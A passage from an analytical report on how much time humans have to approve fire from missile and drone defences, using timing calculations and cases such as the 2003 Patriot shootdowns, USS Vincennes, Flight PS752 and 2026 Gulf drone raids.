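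The Israeli example complicates this defence. The officer was working through a list of targets, not stopping missiles, and still spent only 20 seconds on each. A large volume of targets and pressure for results can make approval an empty formality even when neither physics nor the enemy imposes a deadline. The illusion of control can therefore spread to decisions that are not urgent, but commanders set the pace of those decisions and can slow it.

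A log of approvals will not show an army whether its officers are properly judging the recommendations they approve. To find out, the army could insert recommendations it knows to be wrong and count how many the officers catch. Approving many decisions together is not necessarily deceptive. Rules of engagement do so openly, after people have argued over the limits, which is very different from a tired officer approving 40 targets with one click.

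### Four kinds of approval

The table gives rough times for four kinds of human check. The driving studies support the shorter times. The longer ones are judgments based on how long it takes to open another image, explain a case to someone or read the relevant rules, and real staffs may be faster or slower.

| Kind of check | What the person does | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex veto | Stops the weapon on a cue, without working out what is wrong | 1–3 seconds | Measured, in drivers |
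| Considered check, simple scene | Takes in the situation and compares the recommendation with it | 8–20 seconds | Measured in drivers; its use for weapons is a judgment |
| Considered check, with other evidence | Calls up other images or reports as well | 1–5 minutes | Judgment |
| Consultation | Explains the case to another officer who is on duty and within reach, and gets an answer | 2–10 minutes | Judgment |
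| Legal review, familiar case | Has a lawyer on hand apply existing rules | 5–30 minutes | Judgment |
| Legal review, new kind of target | Has lawyers examine the intelligence, the law and the expected harm to civilians | Hours or days | Judgment |

The ship in the earlier example has 82 seconds of slack against the slower missile, enough for a considered check of a simple scene. It has 20 seconds against the faster missile, which is enough for a reflex veto but allows a considered check only if the missile comes alone and the crew is already watching. Neither interval is long enough for a consultation.

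## Intercepting ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles

Missile defence is the strongest case for machine-speed response, because the missile's flight time sets the deadline and a hit may kill hundreds of people. The time a crew has to decide still depends on the type of missile, and lack of time explains less about the best-documented air defence mistakes than one might expect.

### From launch to impact

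A ballistic missile uses its engine only at the start, for about a minute if its range is short, and then coasts. Ignoring air resistance, a missile on the path that needs the least speed flies for about √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is 9.8. At a range of 300 km, the flight lasts 247 seconds, just over four minutes, and peaks at about 75 km. A missile fired the same distance at 30 degrees instead of 45 peaks at 43 km and arrives a minute sooner.

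Suppose such a missile, fired at 45 degrees, is heading for a city with an air-defence battery beside it. The battery's radar can pick it up 100 km away. Tracking, computing and launching take six seconds, as on the ship in the earlier example. The interceptor averages 1,000 m/s and must hit the missile at least 15 km from the city. These are round numbers, and real systems differ. Counting from the launch:

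1. 0–60 seconds: satellites detect the heat of the engine.
2. 180 seconds: the battery's radar picks up the missile, which covers the remaining distance at about 1,500 m/s.
3. 186 seconds: the battery has a track and can fire.
4. 222 seconds: an interceptor that leaves any later will meet the missile too close to the city.
5. 237 seconds: the interceptor meets the missile.
6. 247 seconds: if the interceptor missed, the missile hits the city.

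The crew has 36 seconds of slack, from 186 to 222 seconds. That is enough time to check a simple scene carefully, but not to consult anyone or attempt a second interception. A second attempt would require launching the first interceptor when the missile was about 112 km away, before the radar had detected it. A commander who wants two chances therefore has to fire two interceptors together.

In the three minutes before radar picks up the missile, officers who receive the satellite warning can get crews to their consoles, call a superior if communications are working, and authorize fire for the next ten minutes at anything falling on a ballistic path. This authorization is unlikely to endanger airliners, because they don't fly anywhere near 75 km. The main danger is that the radar will track something that isn't there.

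Cruise missiles have wings and stay in the atmosphere, with an engine that runs for the whole flight. At 240 m/s, one takes about 70 minutes to fly 1,000 km. If it flies 50 m above flat ground, a radar on a 20 m mast first sees it at about 48 km, so defenders have no warning for most of the flight unless an aircraft or a radar earlier on its route reports it.

A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket and then glides through the upper air at more than five times the speed of sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on these weapons gives China's DF-17 missile, which carries one, a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km. At an average of 2,000 m/s, a 1,500 km flight takes about 12.5 minutes. The table assumes that the glider has slowed to 1,700 m/s by the last 100 km and that the same battery defends against all three weapons.

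| | Short-range ballistic missile | Cruise missile | Hypersonic glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance flown | 300 km | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| Launch to impact | 4 minutes | 70 minutes | 12–13 minutes |
| Battery's radar first sees it at | 100 km | 48 km | 100 km |
| From then to impact | 67 seconds | 200 seconds | 59 seconds |
| **Slack** | **36 seconds** | **117 seconds** | **29 seconds** |

The cruise missile leaves the crew nearly two minutes, enough time to check other evidence. They need that evidence because the cruise missile looks the most like an aircraft of the three. A friendly pilot returning low and fast with a broken transponder can look like a cruise missile.

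### What hypersonic gliders change

Speed is the smallest part of the problem that hypersonic gliders pose. A glider travels no faster than a warhead on an ordinary ballistic missile, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the United States would probably detect its launch just as it would any other. A ballistic missile fired over the same 1,500 km would land in about ten minutes, a little sooner than the glider. It would also fall much faster and leave the battery in the table almost no slack.

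Gliders give less warning than ballistic missiles because they fly lower. The ballistic missile climbs to about 350 km, where a large early-warning radar can follow it for nearly the whole flight. A glider at 40 km comes over the same radar's horizon only when it is about 840 km away, which leaves seven minutes. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Report to Congress Hypersonic Missile Defense*, a repost of an official report, says more generally that most ground radars detect these weapons late, leaving little time to launch interceptors. The shorter warning mainly affects commanders who follow the early-warning picture, because the battery crew sees either weapon only in the last minute.

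Gliders also manoeuvre, and this is probably the bigger change. Once a radar has followed a ballistic missile for a few seconds, a computer can extend the arc and predict the district where it will land. A glider 800 km away can turn ten degrees and end up 140 km to one side, so commanders don't know until late in the flight which city to warn or which battery will be able to intercept it. They can still warn every city in reach and authorize all the batteries along the possible paths to fire, which takes one decision and a few minutes, but they can't study a single engagement in advance.

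Better tracking from space would restore some of that time. The Pentagon is developing defences against gliders, including the Golden Dome programme, though experts disagree about their cost and whether they can work. European governments depend on the United States even for their first warning. *Russia’s Use of Oreshnik Raises Questions Over Europe’s Missile Detection Gaps* (Kohanets, 2026) reports that they rely on American infrared satellites and on a US-built radar at Fylingdales in northern England that can track objects about 5,600 km away.

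In 2026, Ukraine's missile defence seems to have been limited mainly by its supply of interceptors. *The Point of No Interception*, an article on the Croatian news site Advance, gives Ukrainian figures for one night when defenders shot down 98 of 115 drones but none of the 24 ballistic missiles or four Zircon hypersonic cruise missiles. At least 17 people died. The article attributes the failure more to a lack of suitable interceptors than to the missiles' speed, and cites President Zelensky's statement that allied deliveries of air-defence missiles in the first half of 2026 had fallen to about a third of the previous year's level. These figures are second-hand and come from one side in the war. If they are roughly right, faster approval would have saved few people that night. A commander with ten interceptors for 28 missiles mostly has to decide which places to protect, and can do that before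 the raid.

### Automatic modes and the decisions they leave

Several defensive weapons can run the whole engagement themselves, from detection to firing. They differ in how much time a person has to intervene.

| System | What it does in automatic mode | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships | Fires at objects inside about 1.5 km that meet set limits on speed and course | When to switch the mode on, the limits, when to hold fire |
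| Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers | Launches interceptors at tracks that match rules the crew has entered, for example on height, speed and direction | The rules, which of them are active, when to override them |
| Patriot, a ground-based battery | Launches at tracks that its software classifies as missiles | The mode, whether launchers stand ready, whether to abort an interceptor in flight |
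| Counter-rocket guns, such as a land version of Phalanx | Fire at rockets, shells and mortar bombs heading for a defended area | The area, sectors of sky closed to fire because friendly aircraft use them, permission to shoot |
| Trophy, fitted to tanks | Fires a burst of small projectiles at a rocket or missile about to hit the vehicle | When to switch it on, especially with infantry walking alongside |

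A mortar bomb fired from 4 km away is in the air for almost half a minute, so the crew of a counter-rocket gun has time to check for friendly helicopters before allowing the gun to fire. A subsonic missile crosses the last 1.5 km to Phalanx in about five seconds, which leaves time for a reflexive veto. A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 200 m/s reaches a tank 100 m away in half a second. Nobody can veto the tank's Trophy defence system in that time, so the only decision is whether to have it on.

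Most of the decisions in the right-hand column are advance authorizations, so more than one person can take part. For example, a captain could require the watch officer's agreement before Phalanx goes into automatic mode, and the two could make that decision as the ship nears a hostile coast.

An automatic mode built for one kind of war can end up being used in another. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been hostile. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years. Patriot covers lower, busier airspace, and under early guidance, crews were not supposed to use the automatic mode. When Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles in 1991, the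 semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, was too slow, so crews switched to the automatic mode, with the operator on the loop. The Army took the apparent success as a reason to trust the system generally. Hawley calls the automatic mode mostly "all-or-none" because operators have few opportunities to steer an engagement short of stopping it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on March 22, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The aircraft did not reply to the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its transponder had lost power without alerting the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the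 UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The Royal Air Force's board thought that a minute would probably have been enough. If the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, and the crew had been trained to fire early and trust the system. They acted within their rules of engagement. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

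People with far more than a minute had already made the decisions that put the crew in this position. The criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on every such weapon in the world. The board thought they should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery began operating while its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it lacked the codes for one of the identification signals that all coalition aircraft used. Planners had set the return route without allowing for the Patriots' locations. In terms of the criterion used here, the advance authorization was badly written, and the crew had 60 seconds to notice the problem.

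The second case happened some days later. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would get a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor turned on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

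A real ballistic missile would have left very little time, so the haste was reasonable. The approval step failed because the tactical director did not know that his order would fire the weapon, not because he was rushed. More time might have helped him remember what mode the batteries were in, but a display showing the mode would have been a simpler fix. An Army board later recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed the recommendation to hindsight.

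Both mistakes stemmed from the small number of enemy missiles relative to friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had wrongly classified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside nine real ones. In fact, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriots hit friendly aircraft. When almost nothing in the sky is hostile, a large share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms can be false. The board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, and it recommended more operator control.

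More control helps only if operators can use it. Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air had weakened. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its users, describes training by rote drill and cites the Army inquiry's opinion that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

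After the second shootdown, the Air Force took the opposite approach and barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that to work, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. The decision did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but requiring another headquarters to approve every shot would have failed badly against an enemy that kept firing them.

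### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying about 290 people over the Strait of Hormuz. Investigators used the ship's tapes to reconstruct the events almost to the second. This timeline, in GMT, comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

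| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | The airliner takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield it shares with fighters. The ship's radar picks it up 47 nautical miles away |
| 06:49–06:50 | The ship starts to send radio warnings. Someone reports that the aircraft is an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | At 28 miles, Captain Will Rogers tells his superior command that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. The command agrees but wants a warning first |
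| 06:52 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles. Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | At 15 to 16 miles the frigate USS Sides sends the last warning. Soon afterwards a crew member reports that the aircraft is descending. It is climbing |
| 06:54:05 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles away |

Accounts differ on how long Rogers had to decide. He made the decision just over seven minutes after the first radar contact, and he knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes the investigators' figure of 3 minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, counted less than a minute, starting from when the aircraft came within about ten miles.

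Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that Rogers had no other prudent course. The aircraft came from a military airfield, flew straight at a ship in the middle of a gunfight and ignored the warnings. Rogers had to fire before it came much closer than ten miles if he wanted to have time for another shot and stay out of range of its missiles. He also could not have cleared up every ambiguity, since an attacker may fly along a civil air route or send a misleading identification code. This is a fair account of the deadline as Rogers saw it.

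Anyone at the right console, however, could have checked the altitude in a second or two. Rogers relied on one officer for the air picture, and that officer told him as a fact that the aircraft was diving at the ship. Crist found that the officer had not tried to check the reports, although his own console showed the aircraft climbing. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude in real time. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the clocks at the two airports differed and the flight was late. The airliner's pilot may not have known that the warnings were for him. Only one, which USS Sides sent 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*.

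Four minutes would have been enough for a careful check by someone with nothing else to do, but Rogers was also fighting gunboats at close range with a jammed gun, and his ship had just heeled over in a hard turn at 30 knots. Part of the time pressure came from the decision to steam Vincennes towards those boats, close to an airfield that airliners used. Crowe defended sending an Aegis ship to the Gulf because Iranian Silkworm missiles could reach a ship in seconds. That is a good reason to have the ship nearby, but it doesn't explain why Vincennes chased the gunboats.

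The case also offers some support for automation, because the radar had the correct altitude throughout and the crew got it wrong. A rule against firing on a climbing aircraft in an air corridor would have spared Flight 655. But Crowe's objection also applies to that rule, and he noted that no one had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type.

Rogers had a second approver. His superiors agreed within about a minute, but they were answering a message that described the target as an F-14. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the crew of Sides, 18 miles away with their own radar, classed the same aircraft as not hostile seconds before Vincennes fired. Giving Sides a veto might have saved the airliner, which another approval based on Vincennes's own report could not have done.

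### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran on January 8, 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US troops a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to AFP's *Iran missile operator who downed jet acted alone* (2020), Brigadier General Amirali Hajizadeh, the Guards' aerospace commander, said the operator mistook the Boeing for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The Kyiv Post's *Iran explains why it shot down Ukrainian passenger plane* reports that he said five seconds. Hajizadeh also said the operator had to get confirmation before firing but couldn't reach anyone because the network was jammed or busy.

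Iran's civil aviation authority found that the crew had made a much earlier mistake, setting up the radar with an error of 107 degrees. DW quotes the authority as saying this "initiated a hazard chain". An airliner climbing away from the airport would have appeared to come from a different direction. The authority also listed the decision to fire without authorization among the causes, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020).

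The ten-second figure may be accurate, but it comes from the service that fired, and it isn't clear when the clock started. The launcher was a Tor, which has a reach of about 12 km. A cruise missile at 240 m/s takes 50 seconds to cross that distance, so the failed calls probably took up some of the available time. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Mistakes That Brought Down Flight 752* also states that a Tor gives its operator little time, and adds that Iran's older version had no camera for seeing targets in the dark. It therefore describes the system as poorly suited to a site near an international airport.

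But the lack of time doesn't explain the shot, because the operator was already required not to fire if he could not get an answer. Obeying that rule might have let a real cruise missile through, and the people who wrote it had presumably accepted that risk. Nothing in the launcher enforced the rule. He fired twice, and the second warhead exploded 12 seconds after the first, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. Requiring two people to approve a shot achieves little if one of them can launch when communications fail. A lock that needed a code from the second person would have prevented the launch, but an enemy could then disable the battery by jamming its communications.

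Iranian authorities had hours to choose a different site for the missile unit or stop civilian flights, and did neither. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, then prime minister Justin Trudeau wrote that Iran's civilian and military authorities bore full responsibility, which places the blame well above the missile operator.

### Kuwait, March 2026

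Outsiders may learn little about these decisions, as a recent case shows. On the morning of March 2, local time, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who believe at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, so a pilot may have made the decision. Central Command would not comment while the incident was under investigation.

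Three Iranian pilots later said on state television that their attack on a US base in Kuwait with two F-5 fighters had caused the confusion. Binnie (2026) reports this claim in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* without confirming it. If the pilots are right, the defenders were looking for a few hostile jets among many friendly ones, much as the Patriot crews had been in 2003. US Central Command gives a single time for all three losses, so the mistakes probably came close together. Without a published timeline, outsiders cannot tell how long each decision took or what the person who fired could have checked.

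## Defending against drone swarms and saturation attacks

Most of the long-range drones that Iran launched at Kuwait and its neighbours in March 2026 fly at about a fifth of the speed of a cruise missile, so defenders usually have plenty of time to deal with one. When a hundred arrive together, some may get through because the defenders have too few people, guns or interceptors. Approving the shots also takes time, and how much that matters depends largely on how far away the defenders first see the drones.

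### Three kinds of drone attack

Long-range attack drones carry explosives to a target that planners chose before launch. The Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia also builds, is 3.5 m long and costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. It cruises at about 185 km/h, or 51 m/s. At that speed, the Shaheds that Iran sent 1,700 km to Israel in June 2025 would have needed about nine hours. Most Shaheds follow a stored route and cannot react to the defence, though Russia has reportedly fitted some with communications equipment.

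Small piloted drones attack soldiers and vehicles near the front. A pilot watches through the drone's camera and steers it into the target by radio or through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Soldiers may not see the drone until it is within a kilometre.

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, defines a swarm as at least three drones that act autonomously and adjust to one another as birds do. Armed forces have shown something like this in live-fire trials, but nobody has used it "on any meaningful scale" in Ukraine, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The Cipher Brief cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian units had used swarming software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time.

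Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 small drones in June 2025, falls between the second and third kinds. Pilots steered the drones remotely, and onboard software took over if the signal failed. The raids of hundreds of drones in Ukraine and the Gulf have consisted mainly of long-range drones on planned routes, though news reports often call any large raid a swarm.

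### A hundred drones at 30 km

Suppose a radar picks up a hundred drones together at 30 km, flying at 50 m/s. They arrive in 600 seconds. If an operator spends 15 seconds on each, which is enough for a considered check of a simple scene, the raid takes 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes of one person's work. Two operators would need 750 seconds and run out of time, while three would finish in 500. As a formula:

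operators needed = N × t / W, rounded up

Here N is the number of drones, t the time for each check and W the time available for checking.

If an officer approves firing on the whole raid at once, N falls to one. The officer can spend three minutes studying the drones' course and looking for civil flights nearby, call a second officer, and still leave several minutes for shooting. Requiring two people to approve each drone separately would double the work, and five operators would have to check drones nonstop until the raid arrived. Requiring several people to approve is therefore much easier for a whole raid than for each drone in it.

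Defenders often have more than ten minutes to respond. A Shahed takes about 65 minutes to cross 200 km of Ukraine, and one operator could check 240 drones in an hour. Detecting the drones can be harder than checking them. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) reports that Russian drones often approach at 50 to 100 m above the ground, where older radars struggle to follow them. Ukraine has added a network of microphones that locates drones by their engine noise.

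Faster drones leave less time for human authorization. Russia's jet-powered Shahed flies at 300 to 600 km/h, according to Sweijs and colleagues, so it would cover 30 km in three to six minutes. Checking a hundred of them separately would take five to nine operators, but three minutes is still enough for one decision about the whole group.

### Running out of interceptors and fire channels

Defenders can also run out of fire channels. A fire channel is whatever is tied up in engaging one target, such as a gun, a radar beam guiding an interceptor, or a pilot flying an interceptor drone. A radar that guides four interceptors at once, for 30 seconds each, can engage eight targets a minute. Even if every interceptor hit, a hundred drones would occupy it for 12.5 minutes, longer than the ten minutes they take to arrive.

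Interceptor drones ease the shortage of ammunition. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) reports that Ukraine built more than 100,000 of them in 2025 and that Ukrainian officials put their success rate above 60%. If each launch has a 60% chance of success, three rounds of 100, 40 and 16 launches would stop about 94 of 100 attacking drones. At the $2,000 to $4,000 CSIS gives for each interceptor, those 156 launches would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, compared with $2 million to $5 million for a hundred Shaheds and about $4 million for a single Patriot interceptor.

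Pilots then become the scarce resource. If a pilot spends ten minutes flying an interceptor to its target and 15 seconds confirming that the target is hostile, automating the flight would save 40 times as much of the pilot's time as automating the confirmation. RUSI notes that one operator can now control 100 drones, whereas a 2007 study predicted a limit of five, even with perfect autonomous systems.

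Someone also has to decide which weapon engages which drone. This decision, called weapon allocation, depends on what each weapon can reach, what the drone threatens and what may arrive next. Ukraine tries to use cheap interceptors against drones and save its Patriot missiles for cruise and ballistic missiles. Russia tries to disrupt this. According to Sweijs and colleagues, it sends large groups of Shaheds to draw fire and reveal where the air defences are, then launches missiles, sometimes trying to catch batteries while they reload. An automatic weapon that fires at everything matching its target description may use up its ammunition on the first wave.

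Computers are well suited to much of this work because 100 drones and 20 weapons give 2,000 possible pairings, which no officer can compare in a few minutes. Ukraine's Krechet control system can track 250 targets and coordinate weapons ranging from Patriot batteries to trucks with guns. Before a raid, a commander can decide which power stations to protect first and how many Patriot missiles to hold back. The software can then assign weapons within those limits, and a person can approve the assignments as a group.

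### Raid sizes and interception rates

CSIS counted 1,422 drones over the United Arab Emirates (UAE) between March 1 and 8, 2026, or about 178 a day. At 15 seconds each, one person could check an average day's drones in 44 minutes. But the drones did not arrive evenly, and CSIS counted 867 across the Gulf on March 1 alone, although that figure may include some from February 28, when the attacks began. Checking those would take 3.6 operator-hours, divided among several countries.

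The UAE's defence ministry said it had intercepted 755 of 812 drones, or 93%, by March 3 (Reuters, 2026). It later raised the total to 1,385 of 1,475, and the newspaper Aletihad reported alongside those figures that the attacks, which included missiles, had killed six people. By the end of March the ministry had counted 1,977 drones engaged (Janes, 2026). Outsiders cannot check these figures. If they are right, the defence kept working against large numbers of drones, but the 6% or 7% it missed still meant that dozens fell inside the country.

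Analysts worried more about the cost than the reaction time. In *War Comes to the Gulf*, Dent, Eisenstadt and colleagues (2026) asked after three days how long the defence could last. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, called the interception rate extraordinary but warned that it might hide "a costly strategic drain", according to Middle East Eye. An analyst quoted by Military Times (2026) said that Shaheds often serve as nightly harassment in Ukraine, whereas in the Gulf Iran used them in a broader missile campaign to stretch defences across several states at once.

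Ukraine has faced larger raids. Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles on May 13–14, 2026, the largest drone attack on Ukraine as of The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). Approving every drone separately would have taken six and a half operator-hours, shared among crews across the country. Russia said it intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones on the night before November 16. Ukraine doesn't usually publish how many it launches, so outsiders can't calculate an interception rate from that claim.

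Ukrainian forces said they stopped about 83% of more than 1,900 drones in the week of November 22–28, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The Ukrainian figures also list jet-powered drones separately. The table adds two single nights, one from Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs 126 of 141 Russian drones* and one from UA.News' *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026). For those nights, the figures for other drones are the totals minus the jet-powered drones.

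| Period in November 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Night of 17–18 | 59 of 73 (81%) | 67 of 68 (99%) |
| Week of 22–28 | 871 of 1,126 (77%) | 91% |
| Night of 28–29 | 55 of 93 (59%) | 46 of 47 (98%) |

The counts include drones that jamming defeated and cheap decoys, which make up part of the second column. On both nights some drones were still in the air when the Air Force reported. Even so, the large gap shows that speed matters as well as numbers. The data don't show whether jet-powered drones got through because people approved shots too slowly. Sweijs and colleagues instead say that the jets are too fast for the gun crews on pickup trucks and can reportedly fly at 9,100 m, above the range of many short-range weapons. Faster approval would not help those weapons hit jets at that height.

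### How much the weapons do by themselves

Much of Ukraine's defence is still manual. Sweijs and colleagues estimate that it has between 600 and 1,500 mobile teams, each with four people, a truck, a cannon and shoulder-fired missiles. Ukraine's commander-in-chief credits these teams with about 40% of all drone interceptions. The table compares them with other counter-drone weapons.

| Weapon | What the machine does | What people do |
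|---|---|---|
| Guns and small missiles on trucks | Other sensors report where the drones are | Find the drone, aim and fire |
| Radar-directed guns such as Gepard, Skynex and Terrahawk Paladin | Track the drone and aim; the newer guns also time shells to burst near it | Supervise, and normally decide when to fire |
| Interceptor drones | Some recognise the target and keep following it through jamming | Launch, choose the target and often steer |
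| Remotely operated machine guns on vehicles | Scan, measure range and show a camera picture | Pick out drones and control the gun |
| Microwave weapons such as Leonidas | Disable electronics in the beam | Decide when to transmit, and keep friendly equipment out of the way |

Approving each drone as a separate target is pointless with a microwave weapon, because one burst can disable many. In a 2025 test in Indiana, the Leonidas microwave weapon brought down 49 small drones at once, The Cipher Brief reports. The operator has to decide whether anything friendly is in the beam. The weapon has a short range and needs a lot of energy, so other weapons would have to destroy part of a raid first.

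Remotely controlled weapons also depend on communications. Kyiv says new speed limits on Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite internet service, have weakened its air defences, according to the Associated Press' *Russia says its air defenses intercept over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026). An interceptor that can finish its flight alone would cope better with a lost link, and a person could still choose its target before the link failed.

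### Ten drones at one kilometre

The case for letting the weapon fire by itself is much stronger at close range. Casey (2025), a US Army major, argues for it in *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy*, which discusses remotely operated machine guns on tanks and other vehicles. A crew member has to control these guns directly, and he thinks even a very skilled operator would struggle to detect, identify and shoot dozens of drones moving at 10 to 50 miles per hour. Coordinating several guns by voice takes time, and typing one digital report of a sighting takes minutes.

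A simple calculation partly supports his claim. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that ten piloted drones approach a vehicle together at 25 m/s, a little above the top speed he gives, and the crew first sees them at 1 km. The gun has a range of 1 km and must hit each drone before it comes within 100 m. Tracking and aiming take six seconds, and the gun then needs four seconds for each drone.

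1. The drones take 36 seconds to fly from 1 km to 100 m.
2. If only one drone came, tracking, aiming and firing would use ten seconds and leave 26 seconds of slack, enough for a 15-second check.
3. With ten drones, the gun alone needs 46 seconds, so some get through even if nobody has to approve anything.

The next table gives the number of drones that one gun stops before they come within 100 m.

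| How people authorize fire | First seen at 1 km | First seen at 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| 15-second check of each drone | 1 | 4 |
| One 15-second check of the group | 3 | 9 |
| Gun switched to automatic beforehand | 7 | 9 |

At 1 km, even one approval for the whole group means the gun stops four fewer drones, any of which might kill the crew. This would meet both conditions for needing machine speed, except that advance authorization probably counts as the better solution. A crew can switch the gun to automatic on reaching an exposed position, then watch with a hand on the override button. Casey proposes much the same, with a human on the loop. The defensive exemption in Directive 3000.09 would probably cover such a gun, because the gun targets equipment, defends a crewed vehicle, and has an operator supervising it.

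If the crew detects the drones at 2 km, group approval doesn't reduce the number stopped, because the crew can finish checking before the drones come within the gun's range. A gun that waits for approval but has an extra kilometre of warning stops more drones than an automatic gun without the extra warning. However, Casey points out that an active radar gives away its own position, so he prefers cameras. Trees or buildings can also hide drones until they are much closer. If the crew first sees them at 300 m, even the automatic gun stops none under these assumptions, because tracking and aiming take six of the eight seconds available.

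More guns would help too. Two automatic guns could stop all ten drones first seen at 1 km, and two guns with group approval could stop six. Better ammunition would have a similar effect. Casey concedes that the Army has no .50-calibre shell that bursts near a drone.

Casey opens with a fictional attack that shows how weak a veto can be. A tank gunner hears a warning tone and wonders whether the gun has spotted friendly drones that recently flew out to scout. He checks the map and sees that these drones are in the wrong place to be the friendly ones. The software then classifies them as hostile and fires a moment later, while he is still unsure what to do. The software is right in the story, but if it had been wrong, he would have had only that moment to stop it.

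### Friendly aircraft in a crowded sky

Warships face a similar problem with aircraft returning from a mission. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had just made their first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ships spent several hours defending themselves. Then, between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., Gettysburg fired at two of the carrier's jets, Marine Corps Times (2025) reports. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other, its pilot said.

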